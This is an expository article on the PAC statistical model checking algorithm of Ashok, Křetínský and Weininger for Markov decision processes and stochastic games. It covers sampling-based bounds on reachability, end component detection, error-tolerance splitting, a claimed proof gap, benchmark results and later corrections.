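# PAC statistical model checking for Markov decision processes: the method of Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger

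## The problem: bounding the behaviour of a system that can only be sampled

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) presents an algorithm that bounds how likely a probabilistic system is to reach a given state when its transition probabilities are unknown and the only way to learn about them is to run it. The algorithm reports an interval for the probability of reaching that state, and the user chooses in advance how large a risk of a wrong interval to accept.

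The work belongs to probabilistic model checking, a branch of computer science that develops methods for computing the probability that a system has a stated property, such as that a network protocol elects a leader or a robot gets to its charging station. Established tools such as PRISM take as input a complete description of the system, including the value of every probability. Such a description may not exist for a robot on unfamiliar ground. The property considered here is reachability, the event that the system ever enters a goal state. Much of the literature treats only this case because many richer properties reduce to it.

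### The model and the question

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states, a set of available actions in each state, and a probability distribution over successor states for each state-action pair. A decision-maker picks an action, and the successor is drawn at random from the corresponding distribution. A strategy, also called a policy, controller or scheduler, is a rule that fixes which action to take in each state. Once the strategy is fixed, only the random transitions remain, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain.

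This small example is cut down from the one that Ashok and colleagues use throughout their paper. The system starts in state s0, whose only action leads to s1. In s1 there are two actions: "back" returns to s0, and "try" leads to the goal with probability p and to a dead end with probability 1 − p. A strategy that always chooses "back" never reaches the goal, while one that chooses "try" reaches it with probability p. The value of a state is the probability of ever reaching the goal from it under the best strategy, so s0 and s1 both have value p.

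A stochastic game adds an opponent. Suppose the opponent controls s0 and has a second action there, which leads to the goal with probability q and otherwise to the dead end. The opponent wants to minimise the probability of reaching the goal, so it uses that action only if q is smaller than p. The value of s0 is therefore the smaller of p and q. In general, the value is the probability of reaching the goal when one player maximises that probability and the other minimises it.

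Values satisfy the Bellman equations, which say that the value of a state is the highest average value of the successors that any of its actions gives. In the example without an opponent, the equations are V(s0) = V(s1) and V(s1) = max(V(s0), p). Setting both values to any number from p to 1 solves them, and the true value is the smallest solution, p. There are many solutions because s0 and s1 form a loop called an end component, a set of states in which a run can stay for ever if the actions are chosen suitably. A procedure that starts from the upper bound 1 and keeps applying the equations stays at 1, because each of the two states has a successor whose bound is still 1. Any method that computes upper bounds has to find such loops and treat them separately.

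If p is known, the rest can be calculated. If it is not, sampling can at best support a statement that is probably true. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, including Weininger, 2026) illustrates this with a coin: after 400 heads in 1,000 tosses, the chance of heads probably lies between 0.3 and 0.5. A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee makes such a statement precise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true value lies in the reported interval of width ε. The error tolerance δ refers to the randomness of the sampling, since the true value is a fixed number.

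### Simulation plus statistics

Statistical model checking replaces calculation by experiment. One simulates finitely many runs of finite length, analyses the outcomes, and reports a confidence interval.

Bounding the behaviour from samples is easy for a Markov chain when the question has a step limit, such as whether the system reaches the goal within 100 steps. Each run of 100 steps gives a yes or a no, so the runs are like tosses of one biased coin. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of successes in N runs differs from the true probability by c or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2Nc²). For c = 0.01, 18,445 runs are enough to keep this bound below δ = 0.05, regardless of the number of states.

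That independence from size explains much of the technique's appeal for Markov chains, where the user often has a full description that is too large to compute with. Kueffner and colleagues point out that the motive is different for MDPs, where the user usually doesn't know the probabilities and running the system is expensive, so the number of samples matters, not the speed of the computer.

Two things make the problem harder than the easy case. The first is that a run may take any number of steps to reach the goal. Once a run reaches the goal, its outcome is known, but a run that has not reached it after a million steps might still do so on the next one. A step limit removes this difficulty. With discounting, where later events count for less, one can cut runs off and bound the resulting error. Unlimited reachability allows no such bound without some knowledge of the system. Even for Markov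 chains, Ashok and colleagues report that other researchers found the first proposed method, from 2005, to be incorrect, and that some later methods require the second eigenvalue of the chain's transition matrix, which is as hard to compute as the answer itself.

The other difficulty is that an MDP's behaviour depends on which actions are chosen. Simulating it under one strategy measures only that strategy, and so gives a lower bound on the value. An upper bound must hold for every strategy, including those not simulated. For reachability it suffices to consider strategies that pick one fixed action per state, but a system with two actions in each of 20 states has more than a million of these. Several earlier tools avoided the problem by choosing actions at random, or by sampling some strategies and keeping the best. If the goal state is a crash, a lower bound is not enough, because the user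 needs to know that no sequence of choices makes the crash more likely than some figure.

### White, grey and black box

How hard the task is depends on what the user can tell the algorithm beforehand. In the white-box setting all transition probabilities are known. Ashok and colleagues define the black-box setting by a short list of what the algorithm has to work with:

- the initial state;
- for a given state, which player moves there and which actions are available;
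- for a given state and action, a successor drawn from the hidden distribution;
- a number p_min, greater than zero and no larger than the smallest non-zero transition probability in the system.

In the grey-box setting, the algorithm also knows how many successors each state-action pair has, but not which states they are or how likely each one is. Many other authors use "grey box" for a stronger assumption, that the successors themselves are known. Kueffner and colleagues note that the two versions become equivalent only once sampling has found every successor. Until then, an algorithm that knows only the number of successors cannot use graph analysis to establish, for example, that some state has no path to the goal.

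The algorithm has more information than the term "black box" may suggest. It can always observe which state the system is in and identify when that state recurs. It can restart the system any number of times, but only from the initial state, so learning about rarely reached parts of the system takes many runs. It also has the complete list of available actions in each state it visits. Without this list, even a PAC guarantee would be impossible, because one unseen action can change the value entirely. In a game, the algorithm also chooses the opponent's actions or relies on the opponent to play fairly during sampling, since the result would be worthless if the opponent held back its best moves until sampling ended.

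The 2019 algorithm and its relatives require the state to be observable, so they do not apply to a system that shows only the available actions and whether the goal has been reached. For partially observable MDPs, the unlimited-horizon problem is undecidable in general, even when the underlying structure is known.

### Why some prior knowledge is unavoidable

Without the bound p_min or some substitute, the problem has no solution. Kueffner and colleagues explain why with the example of a coin tossed until it shows heads. The probability that heads ever comes up is 0 if the chance of heads on each toss is zero, and 1 if that chance is anything above zero, however small.

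Now suppose the coin has shown a million tails in a row. This record is certain if heads is impossible, and it has probability about 0.999 if the chance of heads is one in a billion. No statistical method can tell these two coins apart from such data, yet their values are 0 and 1, so the only interval that is safe for both runs from 0 to 1. More tosses do not help in principle, because for any number of tosses there is a coin whose chance of heads is small enough to make an unbroken run of tails almost certain. The problem arises because the horizon is unlimited. If the question covered only the first 100 tosses, the one-in-a-billion coin would have a value of about one in ten million, which is practically the same as zero.

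Given p_min, the chance of heads is either zero or at least p_min. In the second case, the probability of n tails in a row is at most (1 − p_min)^n. Once this drops below the error tolerance δ, one may conclude that heads is impossible and accept the small risk of being wrong. For δ = 0.05, that takes 299 tosses if p_min is 0.01 and about three million if it is one in a million. Any smaller positive number is also a valid bound but requires more tosses. The question is simpler in the grey-box setting, where the number of successors is known. If the toss has one successor, a single tails shows that heads is impossible, and if it has two, heads is possible however many tails have come up.

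Ashok and colleagues, following earlier work on Markov chains, name two sources for the lower bound p_min. For chemical reactions, bounds on the reaction rates are typically known. For models written in PRISM's language, one can infer the bound from the text of the model without building its states. In both cases, a partial description of the system is already available. By contrast, Kueffner and colleagues cite the view that, when the probabilities are error rates that depend on uncertain outside forces, a list of possible transitions is easier to justify than a lower bound on their probabilities. Sampling alone cannot confirm p_min, because a rare transition that has not yet occurred does not appear in the data. The PAC guarantee is therefore conditional on p_min being correct, and δ does not cover the risk that it is wrong.

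### Two earlier methods and their cost

Two groups gave PAC guarantees for MDPs with unlimited horizons in 2014. In *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, Fu and Topcu (2014) wanted to control a robot on unknown terrain. Their algorithm divides the states into known ones, where every action has been sampled enough times, and unknown ones. It then merges all the unknown states into one and treats it as part of the goal. A strategy that is optimal in this altered model either does nearly as well as possible in the real system or has a good chance of reaching an unknown state, which yields new data. The algorithm stops when every state is known.

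The number of steps is polynomial in the size of the system, 1/ε, 1/δ and the mixing time T. T is the number of steps after which, from every state, the optimal strategy's probability of having reached the goal is within a small tolerance of its probability of ever reaching it. The user must supply T or an upper bound on it, which serves the same purpose as p_min in the coin example. With the one-in-a-billion coin, the probability of having reached the goal takes about 4.6 billion tosses to come within 0.01 of its eventual value, so knowing that T is at most 100 rules that coin out.

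Few users will know T, however. Ashok and colleagues object that T is at least as hard to compute as the value and can be exponential in the size of the system. Fu and Topcu suggest estimating an upper bound, or starting with T = 1 and raising it step by step. With the second approach it is unclear when to stop, because a value that has barely changed for a thousand steps may still be far from its limit. The method also needs the number of states and the ability to restart in states other than the initial one, and it returns a strategy only after it has learned the whole system.

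On an eight-state example with T = 15, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, Fu and Topcu report 274,968 steps and 35 seconds of computing. These figures rest on a doubtful criterion for when a transition counts as known. It compares the permitted error with the variance of the estimated probability, but the width of a confidence interval depends on the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The step counts reflect this. Halving ε from 0.02 to 0.01 roughly doubled them, from 136,403, whereas halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times the data. Their proof requires estimating each transition probability to within about 0.00003 in this example. At that accuracy, a standard 95 per cent interval for a transition with probability one half takes more than a billion samples.

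*Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (Brázdil, Chatterjee, Křetínský and colleagues, 2014) presents the other method, which requires p_min and upper bounds on the number of states and of actions per state instead of the mixing time. The paper also shows how to detect end components during simulation and merge each into a single state, which removes the false solutions of the Bellman equations. Every simulation starts in the initial state.

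Their algorithm adapts delayed Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning technique from 2006. For each state-action pair, it stores only an upper and a lower bound on the value, without estimating transition probabilities. Whenever a simulation uses the pair, the algorithm adds the successor's current bounds to running totals. After m visits, it averages each total. If an average improves on the stored bound by a clear margin, the algorithm replaces the bound with that average, adjusted slightly to allow for sampling error. If not, it eventually stops trying to update the pair until a bound changes somewhere else.

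The method needs so many samples because of the delay m, the number of visits to a state-action pair before its bound can change. The delay must be long enough for the average to be reliable to within a margin ε̄, which makes m proportional to 1/ε̄² apart from a logarithmic factor. The margin must be tiny because information about a distant state may reach the initial state only through a long chain of unlikely transitions. With |S| states, this chain can scale the information down by a factor as small as p_min^|S|, and ε̄ shrinks in proportion. For ten states with one action each, p_min = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the constants in a later revision of the method give a delay of about four trillion visits. Each additional state more than quadruples this number.

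Ashok and colleagues calculated how many steps the 2014 method needs before it can attempt an update. On their toy example, where the value is the chance of winning one fair toss, it needs more than 10^9. For "consensus", a benchmark model with 272 states, it needs about 10^338. For comparison, the universe is roughly 10^26 nanoseconds old. Nobody could run such an experiment, and the experiments in the 2014 paper cover only a companion algorithm for fully known systems. Two entries in the 2019 list look swapped, with 10^2,675 steps for a model of 7 states and 10^17 for its 1,023-state version, but this hardly affects the conclusion. Their method avoids the delay by estimating the transition probabilities themselves, so that a handful of samples can already tighten a bound.

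*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) is a complete rewrite of the 2014 paper and corrects several errors. Some of the original proofs concerned slightly different algorithms from the ones in the main text. One lemma was false as stated, because the algorithm may never settle on a nearly optimal strategy, and its proof applied a bound for independent random variables to dependent ones. Brázdil and colleagues also found a closely related mistake in the 2006 paper on delayed Q-learning from which they had started. The new version has a simpler update rule and a repaired proof that the method is probably approximately correct.

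For systems without end components, the revised bound on the number of steps is still a polynomial in p_min^(−|S|), and so exponential in the number of states. Brázdil and colleagues call their bounds "rather impractical". Their stated aim is to show that a PAC guarantee on unlimited reachability is possible for any finite MDP using finitely many samples, taken only from the initial state, given p_min and a bound on the number of actions.

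## How the algorithm turns samples into bounds

The 2019 algorithm simulates runs of the system, counts the outcomes, and uses those counts to compute an upper and a lower bound on the value. If the bounds are still too far apart, it simulates more runs and recomputes the bounds.

### Estimating the transition probabilities

During the runs, the algorithm counts how often each state-action pair led to each successor. It stores one number per transition, which is more than delayed Q-learning needs. In the worst case, memory use grows with the square of the number of states, but in typical benchmark models an action has only a few successors and the difference is negligible.

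Suppose the runs have used a pair n times, and n_t of those samples led to successor t. The observed frequency n_t/n may be too high by luck. By Hoeffding's inequality, it exceeds the true probability by c or more with probability at most exp(−2nc²). (The version for errors in both directions has an extra factor of 2. Here only overestimates can make a bound wrong, because an underestimate just makes the interval wider.) Setting this expression equal to δ_T, the error tolerance for a single transition, and solving for c gives

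c = √( ln(1/δ_T) / 2n ).

The algorithm subtracts c from the observed frequency and replaces a negative result with zero:

p̂(t) = max(0, n_t/n − c).

With probability at least 1 − δ_T, this lower estimate does not exceed the true probability. Halving c takes four times as many samples. Reducing δ_T takes far fewer extra samples than reducing c by the same factor, since cutting δ_T from 0.1 to 0.0001 only doubles c for a given number of samples.

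### From estimates to bounds

Every state starts with a lower bound L of 0 and an upper bound U of 1, except the goal, where both are 1. The Bellman equations would now average the successors' bounds, weighted by the transition probabilities. The estimates p̂ add up to less than one, however, so some probability remains unassigned. The algorithm treats this remainder as if it led to a state of value 0 when it computes the lower bound, and to a state of value 1 when it computes the upper bound:

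L(s, a) = Σ p̂(t)·L(t)

U(s, a) = Σ p̂(t)·U(t) + (1 − Σ p̂(t))

The sums include only the successors observed so far. Omitting a successor that no run has reached yet causes no error, because its probability is part of the remainder. Each state's bound is then the highest bound among its actions if the state belongs to the maximiser, the player who wants to reach the goal, and the lowest if it belongs to the opponent.

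Ashok and colleagues work this out for the action "try" in state s1, which has an even chance of reaching the goal or the dead end. In this example, the algorithm already has an upper bound of 0 for the dead end and has sampled "try" five times, with an unlucky one success and four failures. For δ_T = 0.1, c is √(ln 10 / 10), or about 0.48. The estimate for the goal is 0, because 0.2 − 0.48 is negative, and the estimate for the dead end is 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32. The lower bound for "try" is therefore 0. The remaining 0.68 might all lead to the goal, so the upper bound falls from 1 to 0.68.

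### Sharing out the error tolerance

That calculation allowed an error probability of 0.1 for each of the two outcomes. The probability that at least one estimate is wrong can be as large as the sum of the estimates' error probabilities, here 0.2. With thousands of transitions, that sum would exceed 1 and the guarantee would be meaningless. The full algorithm therefore starts from the overall error tolerance δ and divides it among the estimates.

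Half of δ goes to the first phase of simulation and calculation, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on, so that the total never exceeds δ. Within a phase, every transition in the explored part of the system gets an equal share. The algorithm can count the state-action pairs there but not the transitions, because it may have missed some successors. Since each successor has a probability of at least p_min, a pair has at most 1/p_min of them. In phase i, the share is therefore

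δ_T = (δ / 2^i) · p_min / (number of explored state-action pairs).

The game version of the example has six pairs: two in s0, two in s1, and one each in the goal and the dead end, where the system only loops. With δ = 0.1 and p_min = 0.5, the first phase has a tolerance of 0.05 for up to 12 transitions, so δ_T is about 0.004. The five samples from before now give c ≈ 0.74 and lower the upper bound only to 0.94. With 500 samples, split evenly between goal and dead end, c is about 0.074 and the interval for "try" is about [0.43, 0.57]. Ashok and colleagues give [0.45, 0.55] for 500 samples, but their calculation uses the undivided δ_T = 0.1. An interval of width 0.1 requires 1,097 samples with the divided tolerance and 461 with the undivided one.

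In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) describe this even split, with Hoeffding's inequality applied to each transition, as the state of the art in tools of this kind and call it "quite naive". In the small example, eight of the twelve shares are wasted on pairs that each have only one possible successor state, so the transition being estimated has probability 1.

### Detecting sets that a run cannot leave

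The calculation for "try" assumed that the dead end has value 0, but the algorithm has to establish this from samples. The dead end starts with an upper bound of 1 and its only successor is itself, so no update lowers the bound. While it stays at 1, the upper bound for "try" also stays at 1, however many failures the runs produce.

The loop between s0 and s1 keeps its two upper bounds at 1 in the same way, even when the bound for "try" has fallen to 0.68. Brázdil and colleagues point out that end components like these are the only reason upper bounds in an MDP fail to converge when the probabilities are known. End components also disturb the simulation, which favours actions with high upper bounds and would keep choosing "back".

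To correct the bounds, the algorithm needs to find out whether a run can leave such a set, and by which actions. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, devised a test for Markov chains that requires only p_min. It uses the same reasoning as for a coin that keeps showing tails: if a pair has an exit from the set, the chance that n samples all miss it is at most (1 − p_min)^n. Ashok and colleagues require this chance to be no larger than δ_T, which means

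n ≥ ln(δ_T) / ln(1 − p_min).

For p_min = 1/3 and δ_T = 0.1, six samples are enough. For p_min = 0.01 and δ_T = 10⁻⁶, about 1,375 are needed. In the example with p_min = 0.5 and δ_T ≈ 0.004, the algorithm can treat the dead end as inescapable after eight passes through its loop.

The original test uses one run at a time. The candidate is the set of states the run currently seems to be circling in, and the run has to visit each of them often enough. In an example with p_min = 0.01, Daca and colleagues need about 500 visits to each of two states for 99 per cent confidence. A single run can pass through an unknown number of false candidates before it reaches a set it cannot leave, so they halve the tolerance with each new candidate. For p_min = 0.01, this adds about 69 visits each time.

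Ashok and colleagues keep their counts from one run to the next, so a later run can stop soon after it enters a set that earlier runs have examined. They count actions rather than visits to states, because states in an end component of an MDP can also have actions that lead out of it. Every candidate in a phase needs the same number of samples. The test for end components uses the same δ_T as the probability estimates and has no separate tolerance.

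Without the test, the algorithm could wrongly lower the upper bounds of s0 and s1 to 0. Suppose "try" can also leave the system in s1, and did so the only time a run used it. All the observed transitions of the maximiser then stay within s0 and s1, as if there were no way to the goal. The algorithm has to wait until it has sampled "try" often enough, and by then it will very probably have sampled a transition that leaves these two states.

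Every pair that appears to stay inside the set must reach the required count, so one rarely visited part of a large end component can delay the test for the whole component. Ashok and colleagues identify this as the next bottleneck and suggest dividing the tolerance unevenly, so that rarely visited parts would need fewer samples.

### Lowering the upper bounds, and why games are harder

Once a set has passed the test, the algorithm can lower the upper bounds of its states. If the set does not contain the goal, the maximiser must leave it to reach the goal, so the probability of reaching the goal is at most that of the best exit. The algorithm takes the highest upper bound among the maximiser's actions that lead out of the set, and reduces any larger bound in the set to that number. In the example, "try" is the only exit from s0 and s1, so both states get its bound of 0.68. The dead end has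 no exit, so its bound becomes 0.

*Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues, 2018) introduced this operation as "deflating", for games with known probabilities. In an MDP, one can instead merge the states of an end component, as the 2014 method does. These states all have the same value because the maximiser can reach the best exit from any of them. In a game, their values can differ because the opponent may block the way to that exit.

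In the game version of the example, the opponent's own exit from s0 reaches the goal with probability q, and "try" succeeds with probability 0.5. If q is 0.3, the opponent leaves at once. State s0 then has value 0.3 and s1 has value 0.5, so merging them would be a mistake. Ordinary updates are enough to bring the bounds to these values. If q is 0.8, the opponent prefers to move to s1, and both states have value 0.5. Ordinary updates leave both upper bounds at 0.8, because any shared value from 0.5 to 0.8 satisfies the Bellman equations. Lowering them to the upper bound for "try" lets them fall to 0.5.

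Whether a merge is correct thus depends on which exit has the higher value, and the algorithm has only bounds on these values. If the values are equal, the bounds may never show it. Kelmendi and colleagues therefore leave the graph as it is and change only the upper bounds. This is safe for any end component whose exits are known, even if the algorithm's estimate of the opponent's preferences is wrong, because the opponent can always choose to stay inside, and the maximiser then gets either nothing or the value of one of its own exits.

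A safe bound may still be too loose. Suppose the opponent controls a middle state and can move left or right. On either side, the maximiser can return to the middle or leave, for a value of 0.3 on the left and 0.6 on the right. The three states form one end component whose best exit has value 0.6. But the opponent will always move left, so the middle and left states are worth only 0.3. The algorithm has to lower the bounds of these two states separately from that of the right state.

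It finds such subsets by setting aside the opponent's actions that look inferior under the current lower bounds and searching for end components in what remains. In this example, it removes the move to the right as soon as the lower bounds show that this move favours the maximiser. The middle and left states then form an end component with a best exit of 0.3. Ashok and colleagues use this procedure with estimated bounds instead of exact ones and add the statistical test for missed exits.

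### The complete loop

Each phase of the algorithm consists of these steps:

1. Simulate a number of runs from the initial state and add the observations to the counts. A run ends when it reaches the goal, or when it returns to an earlier state within an end component that has passed the exit test.
2. Compute δ_T for this phase and the estimates p̂ for all observed transitions.
3. Reset the bounds to 0 and 1, or to 1 and 1 for the goal.
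4. Update the bounds of all explored states, then lower the upper bounds in end components. Repeat this a fixed number of times.
5. Stop if the bounds of the initial state are less than ε apart. Otherwise, begin the next phase.

In the first phase, the simulation chooses actions at random. In later phases, it uses the bounds from the previous phase, picking the action with the highest upper bound in the maximiser's states and the one with the lowest lower bound in the opponent's. A high upper bound means that an action either is good or has too few samples, and more samples are useful in both cases. The runs also avoid parts of the system that good play would not enter, so the algorithm can often leave these unexplored. The user sets the number of runs per phase.

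Ashok and colleagues compute all the bounds of a phase from one fixed set of counts, because every new set of estimated probabilities brings a new chance of error, and these chances add up. The method of Kelmendi and colleagues, by contrast, updates its bounds after each run when the probabilities are known. Each phase starts afresh, so errors in earlier bounds do not carry over. The halving tolerances cover the risk that any phase goes wrong.

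Because of the halving, later phases need more samples to reach the same width. In the worked example, if the number of pairs stays at six, δ_T in the tenth phase is about 0.000008. For the same number of samples, c is then 46 per cent larger than in the first phase, and matching the earlier width takes about 2.1 times as many samples. The algorithm has more samples by then because the counts carry over from phase to phase.

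In phase i, the number of repetitions in step 4 is 2^i times the number of explored states. A limit is necessary because poor estimates can keep the bounds apart however long the calculation continues, and bounds that barely change don't show that it has finished. This number lets information travel through the whole explored model even in the first phase and gives later phases more repetitions. The user can stop the algorithm after any phase and keep the current interval, even if it is wider than ε.

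### What changes in the grey-box setting

Once the algorithm has seen as many successors of a state-action pair as the pair is known to have, it can check directly whether any of them lies outside a given set, so it no longer needs the statistical test. It then needs one pass through the dead end's loop instead of eight. When p_min = 0.01, it needs enough samples to see every successor at least once, instead of 1,375.

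Kueffner and colleagues describe a way to get from the black-box setting to the grey-box setting by using part of the error tolerance to find the successors of each state-action pair. Once the lower estimates for a pair's observed successors add up to more than 1 − p_min, the pair can't have another successor, because that successor would need a probability of at least p_min. The algorithm can then continue as in the grey-box setting with the rest of the tolerance.

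Knowing all the successors also improves the bounds. The unassigned probability must belong to states that the algorithm has already seen, so it no longer has to assume values of 0 and 1. It uses the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound among the successors instead:

L(s, a) = Σ p̂(t)·L(t) + (1 − Σ p̂(t)) · min L(t)

U(s, a) = Σ p̂(t)·U(t) + (1 − Σ p̂(t)) · max U(t)

This makes no difference for "try", because its successors are the goal and the dead end, with values 1 and 0. The gain is large for actions that always lead to the same state. For example, a chain of ten such steps might end in the goal, with enough samples for c = 0.074 at each step. In the black-box setting, each step multiplies the lower bound by 0.926, so the first state's lower bound is only 0.46, although its value is 1. In the grey-box setting, one sample of each step is enough to raise that bound to 1.

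## What was proved and measured, and what later work corrected

Ashok and colleagues prove that whenever the user stops their algorithm, and however many simulations it runs per phase, the current interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ (Theorem 1). This guarantee does not limit the interval's width, so a program that always returned [0, 1] would also satisfy it. They also prove that for every desired width ε, there is a choice of phase lengths with which the algorithm finishes with probability 1 and returns an interval narrower than ε (Theorem 2).

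### A gap in the proof of Theorem 1

The only probabilistic part of the proof is the assumption that no lower estimate p̂ in any phase exceeds the true probability. δ is divided among the estimates so that this assumption fails with probability at most δ. The rest of the proof is meant to show that every change to the bounds is correct as long as the assumption holds. For the ordinary updates, this follows directly from the formulas for L and U.

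Lowering the upper bounds in an end component is harder to justify. If the maximiser has an exit that no sample has taken, the algorithm may lower a bound too far. According to the proof, the assumption rules this out. All samples of the exiting pair stayed inside the set, so the lower estimates for the successors inside should add up to more than 1 − p_min. Their true probabilities add up to at most 1 − p_min, so at least one estimate would have to be too high.

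This works only if p_min is larger than M·c, where M is the pair's number of successors. At the number of samples that the exit test requires, and with p short for p_min, the condition becomes

p² + (M²/2)·ln(1 − p) > 0.

This condition fails in every relevant case, although the paper states that it holds for every M and every p between 0 and 1. A pair with an overlooked exit has at least two successors, one inside the set and one outside, so M ≥ 2. The left side is then below p² − 2p, which is negative. For example, when M = 2 and p = 0.5, the left side is 0.25 − 1.39, or about −1.14.

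The algorithm can overlook an exit even when every estimate is correct. In the example with p_min = 0.5 and δ_T ≈ 0.004, the test requires eight samples. Suppose all eight stay inside the set by bad luck, although the chance of leaving is one half. Then c is about 0.585 and the lower estimate for staying is 0.415, which is still below the true 0.5.

This objection comes from putting numbers into the proof, not from the literature, and it seems to concern how the proof divides δ more than the method itself. Eight samples all miss the exit with probability 0.0039, which is small enough, but the proof reserves no part of δ for that event. The apparent repair is to split each phase's tolerance equally between errors in the estimates and successors that remain unseen after the required number of samples. That halves δ_T, which requires about 13 per cent more samples when δ_T is 0.004 and 5 per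 cent more when it is one in a million. Without the repair, the same sum still limits the total error probability to 2δ.

There seems to be no published correction, though Weininger's doctoral thesis, *Solving Stochastic Games Reliably* (2022), may revisit the proof. Kueffner and colleagues treat the 2019 method as sound and do not discuss this step.

### How many samples Theorem 2 asks for

The interval is guaranteed to be narrow only if the estimates are not far too low either. The proof of Theorem 2 therefore uses the two-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality, which makes c slightly larger (by 6 per cent for δ_T = 0.004). Ashok and colleagues say in a footnote that they proved the theorem only for this more cautious estimate. They write that "it is unclear whether" the algorithm printed in the main text converges.

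The proof cuts every run off after r steps, with r large enough that the cut changes the value by at most ε/4. For a system with |S| states, it then requires this many samples of every relevant state-action pair:

n ≥ 32 · ln(2/δ_T) · |S|² · r² / (ε² · p_min^(2·|S|·r)).

With three states, ten steps, p_min = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and δ_T = 0.1, that is about 10^25 samples, which would take some 300 million years to collect at a billion per second. The user would also have to know |S| and r to choose the phase lengths, and r is the same kind of information as the mixing time in Fu and Topcu's method. Ashok and colleagues say the theorem is mostly of theoretical interest and recommend relying on Theorem 1.

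Most of the 10^25 comes from one loose step in the proof. To bound the error of a state, the proof takes the successor that contributes most and multiplies that contribution by 1/p_min, so in this example the error bound at least doubles with every step. But the weights on the successors' errors add up to 1, so their weighted sum cannot exceed the largest of them, and each step adds at most 2c/p_min. With this tighter calculation, about 3.8 million samples per pair are enough in the same example. The calculation covers only the lower bound, since the upper bound also depends on how quickly the bounds in end components fall.

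### The experiments of 2019

Ashok and colleagues built the algorithm into PRISM-games, a version of PRISM for stochastic games, and tested it on 16 combinations of a model and a property, 11 with MDPs and 5 with games. They ran each 10 times, for up to 30 minutes on a single processor core, and report 10,000 simulations per phase.

In the grey-box setting, the interval was narrower than 0.01 on 15 of the 16 benchmarks. In the black-box setting, it was narrower than 0.1 on only 6, and it stayed at [0, 1] on 5. On four of those five, the program did not finish the first round of simulations. Shorter rounds let it begin the calculation, but the interval still did not narrow.

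The appendix gives the intervals themselves and adds four Markov chains. These five rows show the range:

| Benchmark | States | Grey-box interval | Black-box interval | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pacman | 498 | [0.5508, 0.5514] | [0.5477, 0.5564] | 0.5511 |
| consensus | 272 | [0.1039, 0.1133] | [0.0694, 0.2404] | 0.1083 |
| rabin-3 | 27,766 | [1, 1] | [0.9739, 1] | 1 |
| wlan-0 | 2,954 | [1, 1] | [0.1332, 1] | 1 |
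| haddad-monmege | 41 | [0.1086, 0.987] | [0, 1] | 0.7 |

The number of states is a poor predictor of how hard a model is to check. The program solved rabin-3 after exploring 7 per cent of its states, but on the 41-state chain the gap between the grey-box bounds was still 0.88 after half an hour.

Eight of the grey-box answers were exact, and in all eight the true value is 1. Meggendorfer and colleagues note that one can find the states with value 0 or 1 from the graph, without estimating any probability, and they left such cases out of their own tests. The eight exact answers are therefore weak evidence of how well the algorithm estimates. The six benchmarks whose listed value lies strictly between 0 and 1 are better evidence, and on five of them the grey-box width fell below 0.01.

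When Kueffner and colleagues wanted to compare their own methods with the 2019 program, they found that it did not divide the error tolerance properly, a bug that may affect all these figures. They reimplemented the method for their comparison and do not say how much the bug changed the published intervals. If the program used too large a δ_T, its intervals were too narrow for the stated confidence. For example, with δ_T = 0.1 instead of 10⁻⁶, c would be too small by a factor of 2.4. The exact answers are the least affected, because any positive lower estimate for the transitions that lead towards the goal is enough to raise the lower bound to 1.

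### Fewer estimates from the same data

Meggendorfer and colleagues kept the sampling unchanged and looked for ways to get narrower intervals from the same samples. One change was to replace Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded random quantity, with intervals designed for yes-or-no outcomes. The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, excludes only those probabilities that would make a result at least as extreme as the observed one too unlikely. After 100 samples with no successes, its upper limit is 0.036 for an error tolerance of 0.05, compared with 0.136 from Hoeffding's inequality. The advantage is much smaller for probabilities near one half. They report reducing the number of samples by a factor of only about 1.3 on average, because they calculated sample sizes for that worst case.

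Using the structure of the graph helps more, because each estimate it makes unnecessary leaves more of δ for the others. An action with one successor needs no estimate, and an action with two needs only one. If the system must pass through a chain of states, it can be enough to estimate the probability of the whole chain. Transitions inside an end component of an MDP need no estimates, since only the exits affect the value.

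For nine model-property pairs, Meggendorfer and colleagues ran the older procedure on a fixed set of samples, then counted how many of those samples the improved one needed to match its precision. The improved procedure reduced the number of samples by a factor of 2 to 134. On the consensus protocol, it needed 754 samples instead of 5,520. Most of these savings require knowing the model's graph, so in the black-box setting they become available only after the algorithm has found the successors with enough confidence.

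### Why checking repeatedly breaks the guarantee

Most later methods, like the 2019 algorithm, alternate between sampling and calculating until the interval is narrow enough. Kueffner and colleagues found that most of these methods use the full error tolerance at every check, which invalidates their correctness proofs. The papers they list include later ones co-written by Křetínský and by Weininger, although the 2019 algorithm had divided the tolerance.

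A confidence interval with error tolerance δ is reliable when the number of samples is fixed in advance. Checking it repeatedly and stopping when the result seems good enough creates many chances for error. Kueffner and colleagues compare this to repeating an experiment until the result "looks right".

They construct a case in which the final answer is always wrong. An action in s1 leads to s2 with probability p and otherwise to a dead end. From s2, a second action always leads to the goal, but the procedure is not given this information. The value of s1 is therefore p. Suppose the procedure samples the first action many times and hardly ever tries the second. The lower bound then stays at 0, and the upper bound is the current upper limit U for p. The procedure stops when the width of the interval, which is U, falls below ε. If ε equals p, it stops exactly when U is below p, so the final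 interval does not contain the true value.

Such a moment is certain to come, because the usual intervals shrink at the rate 1/√n as the number of samples n grows. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the observed frequency differs from the true probability by more than any fixed multiple of 1/√n infinitely often. The reported interval is therefore wrong with probability 1, even though each check has an error probability of at most δ.

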